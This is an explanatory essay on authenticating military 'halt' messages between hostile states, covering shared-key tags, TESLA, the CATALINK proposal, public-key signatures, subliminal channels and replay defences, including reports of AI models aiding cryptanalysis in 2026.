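B checks a tag by computing it with the shared key, so B can also forge any message it can check. Simmons notes that armies tolerate this in their own communications because commanders and subordinates trust each other not to invent orders or disown them. Enemies who share a key have to worry that the other side will invent messages or disown the ones it sent.

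If B publishes a halt message from A along with radar tracks showing A's guns firing five minutes later, neutral experts can confirm that the message's tag is correct but not which state made it. A could exploit the same doubt by sending a real halt message, violating it, and claiming that B wrote the message.

This weakness matters when the two sides later argue in front of others. It does not affect B's decision to stop, because B knows it did not write the message.

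It also matters inside B, because B's president has to rely on the signals officers who hold the key, and any one of them could write a halt and present it as coming from A. The tag would not help the president tell this forgery from a genuine message sent by A's headquarters.

Simmons describes a partial remedy that the American military used. The National Security Agency printed matching pairs of random codes and sealed each code in a tamper-evident packet. The sender opened a packet, added the code to the message and encrypted both together. The receiver decrypted the result and compared the code with the one in the matching packet. Anyone whose packet was still sealed had good evidence that they had not sent the message.

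A might want such evidence if B falsely claimed that A had sent a halt message. But the scheme depends on a third party, the agency, to make the packets for both correspondents. If A had printed the codes itself, as each side made its own tapes for the hotline, A would know them without opening the packet, so an unbroken seal would not show that A hadn't sent the message. Simmons also devised codes in which an arbiter helps to set up the keys, so that neither sender nor receiver can cheat the other undetected. Two enemies would have to agree on the arbiter before the dispute began.

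Even if A and B accept that outsiders can never judge between them, they should not use one key in both directions. If they did, an attacker could record A's request to B and play it back to A, whose equipment would find the tag correct and attribute the request to B. Using a separate key for each direction prevents this, as does naming the sender inside the tagged message.

### A key in every drone

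A shared key is only as safe as the less careful state keeps it. A thief who copies it from either A's headquarters or B's can send B a false halt with a valid tag. A lapse in B can therefore let someone forge a message from A, even if A guards its own copy well.

If each capital holds one copy of the key, the two governments can protect it with safes, guards and paired officers. The danger grows if B wants its weapons to stop without waiting for orders, because every drone then has to carry the key to check A's message itself. This arrangement is called direct recognition.

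Suppose B flies 5,000 drones with the same key, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per month of coming down where somebody can recover it and read its memory. The chance that the key is exposed in a given month is over 99%. These figures are invented, but so many drones are lost in war that B should expect the key to be exposed. State A would gain little from recovering a drone because it already has the key, but a third country or a militia could use the key to halt all 5,000 drones with one broadcast.

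B could give each drone its own key, so that a captured wreck would expose only that drone's key. A would then need a separate tag for each drone. At 128 bits each, 5,000 tags come to 80,000 bytes, which would take nearly two and a half hours to send at 75 bits a second. B would also have to give its enemy a list of keys as long as its list of drones. Loading each drone with only one day's keys limits how long a thief can use them, but a day is long enough for an offensive.

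A shared key therefore suits a gateway at B's command post much better than a fleet of drones, because the gateway's key can stay in a few well-guarded rooms. If the drones have to check A's message themselves, they need a way to check tags without being able to make them.

### Releasing the key late

In 1972, Simmons and two colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, worked on a related problem. The United States wanted to place seismic sensors in the Soviet Union to verify a proposed ban on nuclear tests. The Americans needed to know that the Soviets had not altered the readings, and the Soviets needed to know that the sensors sent nothing else. The designers left the readings unencrypted and attached a short tag computed with a secret key. The Soviets could read the data but not interpret the tag, which might have hidden a few bits of intelligence. The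 Americans would hand over the key later so that the Soviets could recompute the tag and confirm that it hid nothing. By changing keys often, the designers could cut the wait to roughly the delay of a two-way satellite link.

TESLA, short for Timed Efficient Stream Loss-tolerant Authentication, also releases keys late, but does so to stop receivers from forging. Adrian Perrig, Ran Canetti, J. D. Tygar and Dawn Song published it in 2000. A would use it like this:

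1. A picks a random number and hashes it again and again to make a chain of keys. Anyone who has one key can hash it to get the keys that A made after it, but nobody can work back to the keys that A made before it.
2. A gives B the last number in the chain, which B loads into its drones. It does not need to be secret.
3. A divides the day into short slots and uses the keys in the reverse of the order in which it made them, one per slot. It tags each message with that slot's key.
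4. After a fixed delay, A broadcasts the key. The drone hashes it to check that it leads back to the number it already holds, and then checks the tag.

A drone can check a message only after A has made the key public and stopped using it. The drone ignores any message that arrives after its key's scheduled release, since anybody could have made the tag by then. Someone who takes a drone apart finds only expired keys and a number that was never secret. If jamming blocks one key, the drone can compute it from the next key that gets through.

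For a halt, the delay is a serious drawback. If A releases keys after 30 seconds, B's drones go on firing for 30 seconds after a genuine halt arrives. B could have them stop at once and resume if the right key fails to appear, but then a forger could stop them for 30 seconds by sending any string of characters with a meaningless tag, and could keep them from firing all day by sending one every 30 seconds.

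A shorter delay before releasing keys requires more accurate clocks. The delay must exceed the message's longest possible transit time plus the largest error in the drone's clock. Suppose A releases keys after one second and a drone's clock is three seconds slow. An attacker can use the released key to tag a false halt and send it to the drone before the drone's clock shows that the key is public. Cheap quartz clocks can drift by a second or two a day, and an enemy can jam the satellite navigation signals that drones usually use to correct their clocks.

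A and B could avoid the wait if they fixed the messages beforehand. A would choose a random number for each halt it might send and give B's drones the hash of each number. To call a halt, A would broadcast its number, and a drone could hash it and stop within a millisecond. This works only for a short list of messages, such as "sector 4, 20 minutes, on 3 May", and each number can be used only once.

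TESLA can convince some third parties that a halt came from A. A neutral state that recorded A's halt before A released the key would know that only A could have made the tag. A state that first saw the message an hour later could not tell who had made the tag, because by then everybody would have the key.

TESLA's best-known use is in Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, whose signals go to phones, cars and ships worldwide. A key shared by all these receivers would soon leak, so Galileo's satellites tag their navigation data under a form of TESLA, usually with 40-bit tags, and release each key about 30 seconds later. A conventional digital signature authenticates the start of the key chain. The EU opened the service to public testing in November 2021 and declared it operational in July 2025. A ship's receiver can tolerate the delay because a satellite's orbital data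 stays valid for many minutes, but the same delay is long for a drone that is firing.

### CATALINK

CATALINK (from "cataclysm" and "link") is the most developed public proposal for a new link between hostile leaders, and it relies on shared keys. It grew out of workshops at Stanford University in 2019. Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, suggested the approach. Nautilus Institute's *Last Chance* (2020), written with two partner organizations, gives the fullest account of the design. The Institute for Security and Technology now leads the project.

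Each leader would have a Puck, a small computer that does little except encrypt, send and display short messages. The designers compare it to a two-way pager from the 1980s or 1990s. They want all of it to be open to inspection, including the processor design, and they chose a core operating system whose code has been mathematically proven to meet its specification. Governments would build their own Pucks from parts they trust. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *About CATALINK*, a second device called the Broker would choose a route for each message. The messages could travel over an always-on network of radio and other relays, which would still pass them on after some relays had failed.

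The designers suggest AES-256-GCM but do not insist on it, because it is an American standard. Each sender would choose its own cipher, as long as it encrypts the text and adds an authentication tag. Moscow could use a Russian cipher and Beijing a Chinese one. Grosse (2020), in *Security Through Simplicity*, wanted a system "simple enough to be reviewed and adopted by skeptical international competitors".

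Letting the sender choose the cipher makes sense for secrecy, since the sender's own words are at risk. For a halt message, the receiver bears more of the risk. If A picks a cipher with a weak authentication tag, a forger could make B stop firing, so B should examine A's choice before accepting it.

GCM also brings back the danger of using a one-time key twice. It computes its tag much as a·m + b does. It keeps the same equivalent of a for every message and uses the cipher to generate a new b from a number that must never repeat. If a Puck lost its place after a power failure and used the same number for two messages, an attacker who intercepted both could work out enough to forge tags.

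The designers chose shared keys partly to dispel worries about quantum computers. Representatives would have to exchange the keys in person before any crisis. The nine nuclear-armed states form 36 pairs, including some whose governments barely speak to each other. The system would also let a leader write to several others at once. If three leaders shared one key for these messages, any of them could impersonate another to the third, so separate keys for each pair would be safer.

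A tag can confirm which Puck sent a message but not who was using it. The designers would require a password and a small physical security key. *Securing the Signal* (Steins, 2025) proposes fingerprint, iris, face or voice checks, and rates voice as the easiest to misuse. All these checks would run on A's own device. B would see only that the device had let the message through, and would have to trust A to have built it honestly.

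Governments could prearrange messages and store translations in advance, so that both sides would immediately understand a code for "no launch detected" in the same way. They could also agree on distress codes to warn that somebody may have compromised the system. If mutineers forced an operator in A to send a halt message, the operator might add such a code, which would give B a reason to ignore the message despite its valid tag. This works only if the mutineers do not know the code.

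The designers estimated that starting the Puck and writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take about ten minutes, including some time for translation. This assumed the best case, with someone ready at the other end. Stored messages could make the process much faster. The cryptography would take a tiny fraction of a second.

Only heads of government and their official successors would use the system. In the notes to the prototype code, n2vi's *hotline*, the developers argue that any doubt about who speaks for a country in a crisis would defeat the system's purpose, and that states would probably refuse to exchange keys if anyone else could use it. Anyone may copy the code, but a copy could not connect without the governments' keys.

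CATALINK's developers say that their code has exchanged a few messages and is a long way from a finished product. The 2020 plan estimated $10 million to $12 million for a Puck prototype and roughly $18 million to $22 million for the network, with a launch planned among nine to fourteen states after two years. In March 2026 the organizers still called CATALINK a blueprint in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations*. The Swiss and German foreign ministries fund it, and the institute's *The CATALINK Brief* calls for more states to support it. Steins (2025), in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, reported that a technical workshop advised bringing in engineers from Russia and China, whose governments would have to trust the result.

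In February 2026 the organizers ran a crisis exercise in Geneva with four fictional nuclear powers. It began with damaged undersea cables, and then more systems failed. Players were increasingly unable to tell deception from technical faults, and events moved faster than they could check what they were hearing. Intermediaries could help authenticate messages, but using them risked serious delay. A tag would have let the players check a message's origin at once, as long as a line still worked.

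Even ten minutes is half of the 20-minute halt that A wants in sector 4. To carry a halt at machine speed, CATALINK would need an always-on receiver, but the design has leaders start the Puck when they need it. It would also need a message with fixed fields for area, start and duration, so that equipment could act on it without anyone reading or translating it.

Leaders would have to give up some control as well. If only a president can send or accept a halt, a president has to be awake and at the keyboard. The two governments could instead use CATALINK to agree on terms in advance, and give their gateways separate keys valid only for halts within those terms. A thief who stole a gateway's key could, for example, stop the guns in sector 4 for 20 minutes, but could not send the other side a message in the president's name.

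## Public-key signatures

Public-key signatures let B's drones verify A's messages without giving them the ability to forge one. B can load A's verifying key into 5,000 drones, and losing any of them will not help anyone forge a halt from A.

### A halt of one bit

The simplest public-key signature is the prearranged halt number that avoids TESLA's delay. A picks a random 256-bit number x, keeps it secret and publishes its hash, y = H(x). To call the agreed halt, such as 20 minutes in sector 4, A later reveals x. The signing key is x, the verifying key is y, and the revealed x is also the signature.

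An attacker who knows y would have to find a number that hashes to it, which nobody knows how to do in any realistic time. B also has only y, so it cannot call the halt in A's name. If A printed y in a newspaper beforehand, any neutral government can hash x and confirm that the halt came from A. The number x is 32 bytes long, so it takes less than four seconds to send at 75 bits a second.

But x can announce only one halt, and it does not show when A sent it. Suppose A reveals x on Tuesday, and an attacker records it while jamming B's receivers. The attacker can send x on Friday at the start of an offensive, and B's drones will stop. Once A has revealed x, B has to delete y from every drone. A drone that had its radio off on Tuesday will still have y and will obey anyone who replays x.

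### From one bit to a whole message

In 1979 the American computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way to sign any message by repeating this trick for each bit. A prepares two secret numbers per bit, one to reveal if the bit is 0 and the other if it is 1, and publishes the hashes of them all. For a sector number of three bits, A needs six secrets:

| | First bit | Second bit | Third bit |
|---|---|---|---|
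| Reveal if the bit is 0 | a₀ | b₀ | c₀ |
| Reveal if the bit is 1 | a₁ | b₁ | c₁ |

Sector 4 is 100 in binary, so A reveals a₁, b₀ and c₀. To make B read sector 6 (110), an attacker would need b₁, which A has not revealed. If A had only one number per bit and revealed it only for a 1, an attacker could turn any 1 into a 0 by leaving that number out.

A must not use the six secrets again. If it later signed sector 3, which is 011, it would reveal a₀, b₁ and c₁, and an attacker with all six could sign any sector.

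In practice A signs the message's 256-bit hash, which requires 512 secrets and produces an 8,192-byte signature. Reusing the secrets then weakens security more gradually. After two signatures, an attacker has both secrets at about half of the 256 positions, so a false halt's hash must match A's signed hashes only at the other 128 or so. A third signature reduces the number of positions that must match to about 64, and a fourth to about 32. The attacker can then vary a serial number in the false halt until its hash fits, which takes about four billion tries, or a few minutes on an ordinary computer.

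Ralph Merkle found a way to avoid giving B a new verifying key for every message. A prepares, say, 1,024 one-time keys and hashes each verifying key. It then hashes the results in pairs, repeatedly, until only one hash, the root, is left. B stores only the root. With each signature, A sends the ten hashes that link the one-time key to the root. The LMS scheme, named after Frank Thomson Leighton and Silvio Micali, combines such a tree with a more compact one-time signature. A full LMS signature, including the ten hashes, takes about 1,450 bytes.

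A is unlikely to send 1,024 halts, but its equipment must record which one-time keys it has used. If a shell destroys the signing device and A's staff restore last week's backup, the new device may reuse a key. SLH-DSA, a standard approved by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in 2024, removes this danger because it has so many keys that the device can pick one at random without recording which it has used. However, its signatures are at least 7,856 bytes long.

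### Signatures from arithmetic

Most signatures in use today rely on problems in arithmetic instead. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman devised RSA in 1977. It relies on the difficulty of factoring, which means finding the primes that multiply to make a large number. Suppose A picks the primes 5 and 17 and publishes their product, 85. To check a signature, B cubes it, divides by 85 and compares the remainder with the message.

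Let 12 again be the code for "hold automated fire in sector 4 for 20 minutes". A sends 12 with the signature 23. B computes 23³ = 12,167, which leaves a remainder of 12, and accepts.

A found 23 by using the primes. It computed (5 − 1) × (17 − 1) = 64, then looked for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 64. That number is 43, and it is A's signing key:

12⁴³ mod 85 = 23.

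Cubing reverses the 43rd power, so B recovers 12. Anyone can factor 85 and work out the exponent 43, but nobody has publicly shown how to factor a well-chosen 617-digit product, the size used in a 2,048-bit RSA key.

An attacker can forge signatures in this bare version by choosing a signature first and then computing which message it fits. The cube of 7 is 343, which leaves a remainder of 3, so 7 is a valid signature on message 3. That message might be the code for some other halt. Real systems therefore sign a padded hash of the message. The attacker can still produce a number with a valid signature, but cannot find a message whose padded hash equals that number.

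Elliptic-curve signatures use a different problem and need only 64 bytes, a quarter of the size of a 2,048-bit RSA signature. ML-DSA, which NIST also approved in 2024, is based on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. In effect, A chooses a list of small secret numbers, uses them to compute the results of a large set of equations, and publishes the equations with small errors added to the results. School algebra could recover the secrets from the exact results, but nobody knows an efficient method once the errors are added.

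### What a captured drone gives away

With any of these schemes, a single signed broadcast can stop all of B's drones, so A doesn't need a list of the drones or a separate tag for each one. B's signals officers also can no longer forge a halt from A.

A thief could still examine a wreck and find a mistake in the checking software that makes it accept bad signatures, and every drone of the same model would have the same mistake. Someone with access to drones still in service could replace A's verifying key with another. Checking a signature also takes more computation than checking a tag, so an attacker might keep a drone's small processor busy with a stream of worthless messages.

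### Sensors that neither side trusted

The closest worked-out case of authentication between enemies is Gustavus Simmons's work at Sandia on seismic sensors to verify a nuclear test ban. One country, the host, had the sensors on its soil, and the other, the monitor, wanted the readings.

In the 1972 design, the monitor released its tag keys late, so the host had to wait to find out whether a tag concealed anything. The readings were also poor evidence for third parties, because the monitor had the key from the start and could have forged a record of an explosion, as could the host once it received the key.

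Public-key methods let the host check each reading as it left, without waiting, because the sensor could sign with a key sealed inside it and the host could have the verifying key from the first day. But the monitor had supplied the signing key and might have kept a copy. If the sensors recorded a real explosion, the host could accuse the monitor of forging the readings, and a neutral state could not have ruled that out.

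Simmons's 1988 paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, presents chained channels as the answer. Host and monitor each contribute an authentication unit, every reading passes through both, and a record counts only if both signatures are valid. A third country can add its own unit. Each participant has to trust only the part that it supplied, even if it presumes that all the others are deceitful. The paper claims four properties for the result:

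1. No part of the data ever has to be secret from any participant.
2. No participant can produce an undetectable forgery, and neither can any group that leaves one out.
3. Nothing that one participant does alone can reduce the others' confidence that the data are authentic.
4. Outside arbiters can be persuaded by logic that the data are authentic.

The third property deals with sabotage. A monitor that wanted to disown a reading could publish its own signing key, so that anyone could have made its signature, but in a chain the host's signature would still be valid.

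Simmons wrote that the technical solution was complete after nearly two decades of development, but he assumed that the sensor worked and considered only deception by falsifying the data. If the host had muffled an explosion, the sensor would have produced an authentic record that showed no explosion.

Unlike a sensor reading, a halt reports a decision that only A can make. If a valid halt also needed B's signature, B could block it by refusing to sign. A neutral state could, however, add a signature to record that it had received A's halt at 14:05. If A published its signing key the next day and claimed it had been stolen, the neutral state's record would show that the halt came before the key was published.

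In 1996 Sandia recommended public-key authentication for the worldwide network that was to monitor the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Timothy Draelos, in *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, argued that public-key authentication suited treaties with many members and advised authenticating the data at every critical station. If the members shared one secret key instead, any of them could forge readings. The treaty has not entered into force, but the network is running, and members can check the digital signatures that its stations attach to their data.

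### Messages hidden in signatures

Many signature schemes use a fresh random number for each signature, so one message can have a vast number of valid signatures. A signer can hide a character in a signature by trying random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature encode that character, which takes about 256 attempts. The signature is still valid, and it looks as random as any other to anyone who does not know about the arrangement. Simmons called this a subliminal channel.

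In the late 1970s, a problem emerged in a plan to count American missiles. According to ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), the United States intended to shuttle 100 missiles among 1,000 launch sites so that the Soviet Union could not target them. A sealed unit at each site would report whether a missile was there, without revealing which site was answering. The Soviets would build the unit's cryptographic module so that they could trust the count.

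The experts had already approved the plan when it reached Sandia, which was to help design the hardware. Simmons realized that a Soviet module could hide extra information in its answers. Ten bits would have been enough to identify one of the 1,000 sites, so the Soviets could have used a system meant only to count the missiles to locate every one of them. The NSA accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the shuttle scheme, and Simmons attributed this to its cost.

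The details are uncertain. Simmons published his account about 20 years later and no longer understood some of his own notes. A ScienceBlogs reader also objected that the treaty set no such limit on Minuteman missiles, and Simmons may have been thinking of the later MX.

In 1993 he showed how much room one common standard, the Digital Signature Algorithm, leaves for hidden messages. Each signature contains two numbers, r and s, where

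s = k⁻¹(h + d·r) mod q.

Here h is the message's hash, d the signing key, k the random number and q a public prime. A receiver who also knows d can work backwards:

k = s⁻¹(h + d·r) mod q.

The signer can therefore use a secret message as k. With a 256-bit q, each signature can hold almost 32 characters, though only a receiver whom the signer trusts with the signing key can read them.

For a halt link, the worst use of the channel would be to steal A's signing key. Suppose A buys a signing device from a foreign maker that has rigged it to leak eight bits of the key in each signature. A 256-bit key would leak completely after 32 signatures. If A signs a test message every two hours, as often as each side tested the hotline, the maker could collect the whole key in less than three days and then forge any halt message from A.

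A scheme with only one valid signature per message closes this channel. In the small RSA example, 23 is the only number below 85 that B would accept for message 12. The one-bit halt leaves A no choice either, because A fixed x when it published y. ML-DSA, SLH-DSA and LMS let the signer make choices that B cannot check. Each state therefore has good reason to build its own signing device, or at least to inspect the one it uses, including the source of its random numbers.

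### A document that State A cannot disown

A signature on a halt message can settle a dispute over who wrote it, which a shared key cannot do. Each government may keep its promises more carefully if it knows the other can prove it made them.

But a government may not want such proof to exist. A's president might ask B for a 20-minute pause while telling the public and A's allies that there will be none. If the request is signed, B can publish it whenever that would hurt A most.

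Something similar happened at the end of the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States secretly promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. On 29 October 1962, Ambassador Dobrynin brought Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, a letter from Khrushchev that put the promise in writing. Kennedy returned it the next day, telling Dobrynin that nobody could know where or when such a letter might surface. The United States removed the missiles by the following April, and the arrangement stayed secret for years. If Moscow had insisted on a signed promise, the United States might well have refused to make any promise at all.

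A shared-key tag lets A deny to third parties that it sent a halt message, because B could have made the tag, but B must then protect a secret key. Ring signatures, which Rivest, Shamir and Yael Tauman introduced in 2001, provide this deniability without a shared secret key. A ring signature proves that one member of a group signed but not which one. If A makes one for the group "A or B", B knows that it did not sign and concludes that A did, while a neutral government cannot tell which of them signed. B's drones need only public keys to check the signature. B's headquarters could forge a halt message to its own drones, but it can already order them to stop.

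Deniability is limited, however, because if A stops firing at the minute named in a leaked message, most people will believe the message was genuine even without cryptographic proof.

Simmons's codes that permit arbitration lie between tags and signatures. Suppose 10,000 numbers could accompany a particular halt. B secretly chooses 100 that it will accept, and an arbiter picks one of those and gives it to A. Each kind of cheat then has about one chance in a hundred:

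- An outsider who guesses has to hit one of B's 100 numbers.
- B can invent a halt with any of its 100 numbers, but the arbiter will uphold it only if B has picked the one that A was given.
- A can send a different number, planning to disown the halt later, but B will accept it only if it is among the other 99.

Larger sets of numbers make all three chances as small as the two sides like, and no amount of computing power increases them. Only the arbiter can settle a dispute, so A's secret request does not become proof that anyone can verify. But the arbiter also knows enough to forge a halt, and two enemies may not find anyone they both trust with that ability.

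Ordinary signatures seem better for halts the two sides expect to defend in public, such as a ceasefire along the whole front. For a brief local pause, an "A or B" ring signature might make it easier for A to ask for one. The two governments could agree on a separate key for each type of halt.

### How long the mathematics will last

A signature scheme can fail if somebody finds a better way to attack its mathematics. In 1994 Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could efficiently factor numbers and solve the mathematical problem that elliptic-curve signatures rely on. No such machine is publicly known to exist. Anyone who had one could compute A's signing key from its verifying key and forge any halt message from A.

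A forger gains nothing from a key that A has retired unless some device still accepts it. B may build a drone now with A's verifying key in a chip that nobody can update, and still be flying it in 2040. The NSA calls this kind of danger "trust now, exploit later". Old signatures also lose value as evidence once anyone can forge them, unless a neutral state recorded them before then.

American deadlines suggest how soon governments want to change to quantum-resistant algorithms. On 1 October 2026 the NSA said that new commercial equipment for national security systems must support these algorithms from 2027, and that operators should by 2030 phase out equipment that cannot. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that a presidential order of June 2026 requires the most important systems to change their digital signatures by 2031 and gives agencies until 2035 to finish.

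AI has added to the pressure, most visibly on RSA. Gudipati (2026), in *50286...78379 (130-digits)*, records that Eric Lu factored RSA-260, an 862-bit challenge number, on 3 September 2026, breaking a record from February 2020. Lu used Devin, an AI coding agent. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published both primes, so anyone can check the result by multiplying them. Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*, reports that the work took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, an average of about 1,100 graphics processors running at once.

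These results came from running a known method well on modern hardware, and larger keys are still far from being broken. *New RSA number factored* rates an 862-bit key about as strong as a 74-bit key for a symmetric cipher. The usual rating for 2,048-bit RSA is 112 bits, so breaking it would take about 2³⁸, or 275 billion, times as much work. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also considers 2,048-bit keys beyond the reach of non-quantum computers.

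However, Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relays an Ars Technica report on a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key, at far lower cost. In November, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that AI agents working with cryptographers had cut the cost of forging 1,024-bit signatures. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remained secure.

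In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, one of the lattice schemes meant to replace RSA. HAWK had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a NIST signature standard. After 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, Claude found a symmetry that nobody had exploited. This reduced the work of recovering a key in the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack does not work on other lattice schemes. Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its strength, but theLMain reason to choose HAWK was its compactness.

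In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks problems on module lattices, the structured kind that ML-DSA uses. Outside cryptographers reviewed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) and found that it would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against the smallest version of ML-DSA, which makes it vastly slower than older attacks that are already impractical. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that the algorithm does not break lattice-based cryptography.

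As one dimension of the lattice increases, the work needed for the attack grows much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. ML-DSA keeps that dimension fixed at 256 and gains strength in another way, so the finding does not directly imply that its keys are weaker. CIRG still expects the attack to improve soon. It advises users to choose the highest security level they can support, combine schemes built on different mathematics, and make each scheme easy to replace.

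Hash functions have held up best. The smaller results that Anthropic listed in July included attacks on the SHA-1 and Poseidon hashes that improved on earlier attacks by less than a factor of ten, and LMS and SLH-DSA use neither hash. Claude also sped up an attack on the AES cipher reduced from 10 rounds to 7, but the attack needs 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages and does not affect the full cipher, which CATALINK's designers suggested.

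A more worrying but less detailed disclosure came on 2 December, when the NSA and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use", though they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying that cryptography. NIST's post-quantum standards do not have these weaknesses. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their methods secret.

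The NSA told operators of sensitive systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap. Matishak and Martin do not name the algorithms, but they note that the NSA did not describe any of them as broken. Cryptocurrencies mostly use elliptic-curve signatures, so a state that planned to sign its halt messages that way has reason to reconsider.

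The secrecy creates a problem between enemies. If A's government has learned how to break a scheme and B's has not, A could forge a halt from B, show it to neutral governments and accuse B of violating it. B would not know that its signatures could no longer serve as evidence.

Simmons's chain suggests a remedy in which each state chooses one scheme it trusts and both states sign every halt with both schemes. A forger would then have to break both. If A chose ML-DSA at its highest level and B chose LMS, the two signatures would total about 6,100 bytes. A fast link would carry them in a fraction of a second, but a slow short-wave link would take almost 11 minutes, more than half of the 20-minute halt.

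The one-bit halt could avoid the delay. On a quiet day, A could prepare 100 numbers, one for each of 100 likely halts, sign the list of their hashes with both schemes and send the signed list over the fast link. In a crisis, A would reveal a single number, which takes less than four seconds. A halt on terms that nobody foresaw would still need the long signatures.

### Shared keys and public keys compared

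The sending times below are for the tag, revealed number or signature alone, at 75 bits a second.

| Design | Can a thief forge A's halt with what B's drone stores? | Can outsiders tell that A made it? | Sending time | Could a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key: one-time tag | Yes | No | Under 2 seconds | No |
| Shared key: HMAC | Yes | No | Under 2 seconds | No known way |
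| Public key: revealed number | No | Yes | Under 4 seconds | No known way |
| Public key: elliptic curve | No | Yes | 7 seconds | Yes |
| Public key: 3,072-bit RSA | No | Yes | 41 seconds | Yes |
| Public key: LMS, 1,024 uses | No | Yes | 2.6 minutes | No known way |
| Public key: ML-DSA | No | Yes | 4 to 8 minutes | No practical way known |
| Public key: SLH-DSA, smallest | No | Yes | 14 minutes | No known way |

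## Freshness, expiry and acknowledgement

A valid tag or signature lets B check who made a halt message, but does not by itself show when A sent it. An attacker without a key can therefore still do harm by controlling when A's genuine messages reach B.

### Replay, delay and reordering

In a replay attack, the attacker records a genuine halt and sends it again later, perhaps just before raiding the sector that it covers.

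A delay attack uses a message that B has not yet seen. The attacker jams B's receiver while recording A's transmission, then delivers the recording ten minutes later. By then A has concluded that B refused, and A has resumed firing, so B stops firing while A is still shooting at it.

Reordering requires at least two messages. If A sends a halt and then a withdrawal, an attacker who delivers the withdrawal first leaves B obeying a halt that A has cancelled.

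Ordinary connected devices have the same weakness. *Attacks on the Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* (Preuß Mattsson, Fornehed and colleagues, 2024) describes a door lock that accepts only encrypted and authenticated commands. The owner sends "unlock", but an attacker holds the command back. The owner tries again, gets in, and later locks the door. The attacker then releases the first command, and the door opens. Refusing to accept the same command twice does not prevent this, because the lock is receiving the delayed one for the first time.

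### Counters, clocks and challenges

The simplest defence is a counter. A numbers its halts, and B records the highest number it has accepted and rejects anything that is not higher. This stops replays and reordering without a clock. It does not stop delay, because B will still accept halt 118 a week late if nothing with a higher number has arrived. Some common protocols also accept messages up to 32 or 64 places out of order, to cope with networks that reorder traffic. B should not allow this, because an attacker could hold back a halt and deliver it after newer messages.

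Counters also fail if either side reverts to an earlier count. Suppose the latest halt was number 117. If B restores its gateway from a backup that ends at 95, an attacker can replay halts 96 to 117. If A's equipment goes back to 95, B will reject A's next 22 genuine halts.

With a timestamp, A writes the time of issue into the message and B rejects anything older than, say, 20 seconds. This limits both delay and replay, but only while the clocks are right. If an attacker pushes B's clock forward, B will reject genuine halts as stale. If the attacker pushes A's clock forward to Friday, A will sign a halt dated Friday, which the attacker can record and replay that day.

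Many airliner systems take their time from satellite navigation signals, which an attacker can imitate. Reuters' *GPS spoofers 'hack time' on commercial airlines, researchers say* (2024) describes a case in which false signals set an aircraft's clocks forward by years and cut off its encrypted communications. Engineers took weeks to reset the aircraft. According to Pen Test Partners' *The unexpected effects of GPS spoofing on aviation safety* (2025), one text link between pilots and controllers fails if their clocks differ by more than a second. Many receivers do not allow their clocks to be set back, so an attacker can push the time forward much more easily than backward. On a battlefield, this makes missed halts the more likely result.

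Plain loss of signal is common too. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) counts about 1.5 million losses in some 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025, or roughly one for every 20 flights. A drone doesn't need the signals to keep time if its crew sets its clock before launch. Even a cheap quartz clock will drift only about a quarter of a second in three hours.

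An attacker can still replay a message within the 20-second time limit, so B also has to remember recent messages. Designers often neglect this. Kerberos, a login system, relies on timestamps, but Mazières observed in *Replay Prevention in Authentication Systems* that most versions still had no working record of recent messages ten years after its deployment.

B can do without A's clock by sending A a new random number, called a challenge, which A signs together with the halt. An attacker cannot have recorded the answer earlier because the number did not exist yet. B needs only a timer to reject answers that take too long. The IETF's *Constrained Application Protocol (CoAP)* standard includes such a check, the Echo option, for devices like the door lock.

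Challenges require an extra round trip over a link that may be slow or jammed. They also suit a gateway better than a fleet. If 5,000 drones each sent a challenge, A would need about nine and a half hours to send 5,000 elliptic-curve signatures at 75 bits a second, and each drone would reveal its position by transmitting.

A gateway can combine the three methods. Counters and timestamps add only a few bytes, so B can use them for every halt and reserve challenges for halts that cover a large area or for times when its clock may be wrong.

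### A complete halt message

The request to "hold automated fire in sector 4 for 20 minutes" can now become a message that equipment can check. A signs all the fields together, so an attacker cannot combine the sequence number from one halt with the area from another.

| Field | Example | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | State A | Somebody presenting another state's halt as A's |
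| Recipient | State B | Somebody forwarding to B a halt that A meant for State C |
| Sequence number | 118 | Replay and reordering |
| Time of issue | 3 May, 14:05:00 UTC | Delay |
| Start | 14:05:30 | One side stopping well before the other |
| Expiry | 14:25:30 | An attacker prolonging the halt by blocking later messages |
| Area | Sector 4, map edition 7 | The two sides using different boundaries |
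| Weapon classes | Guns and attack drones, but not air defence | Disputes about which weapons must stop |
| Key identifier | A-17 | A key for local halts stopping the whole front |
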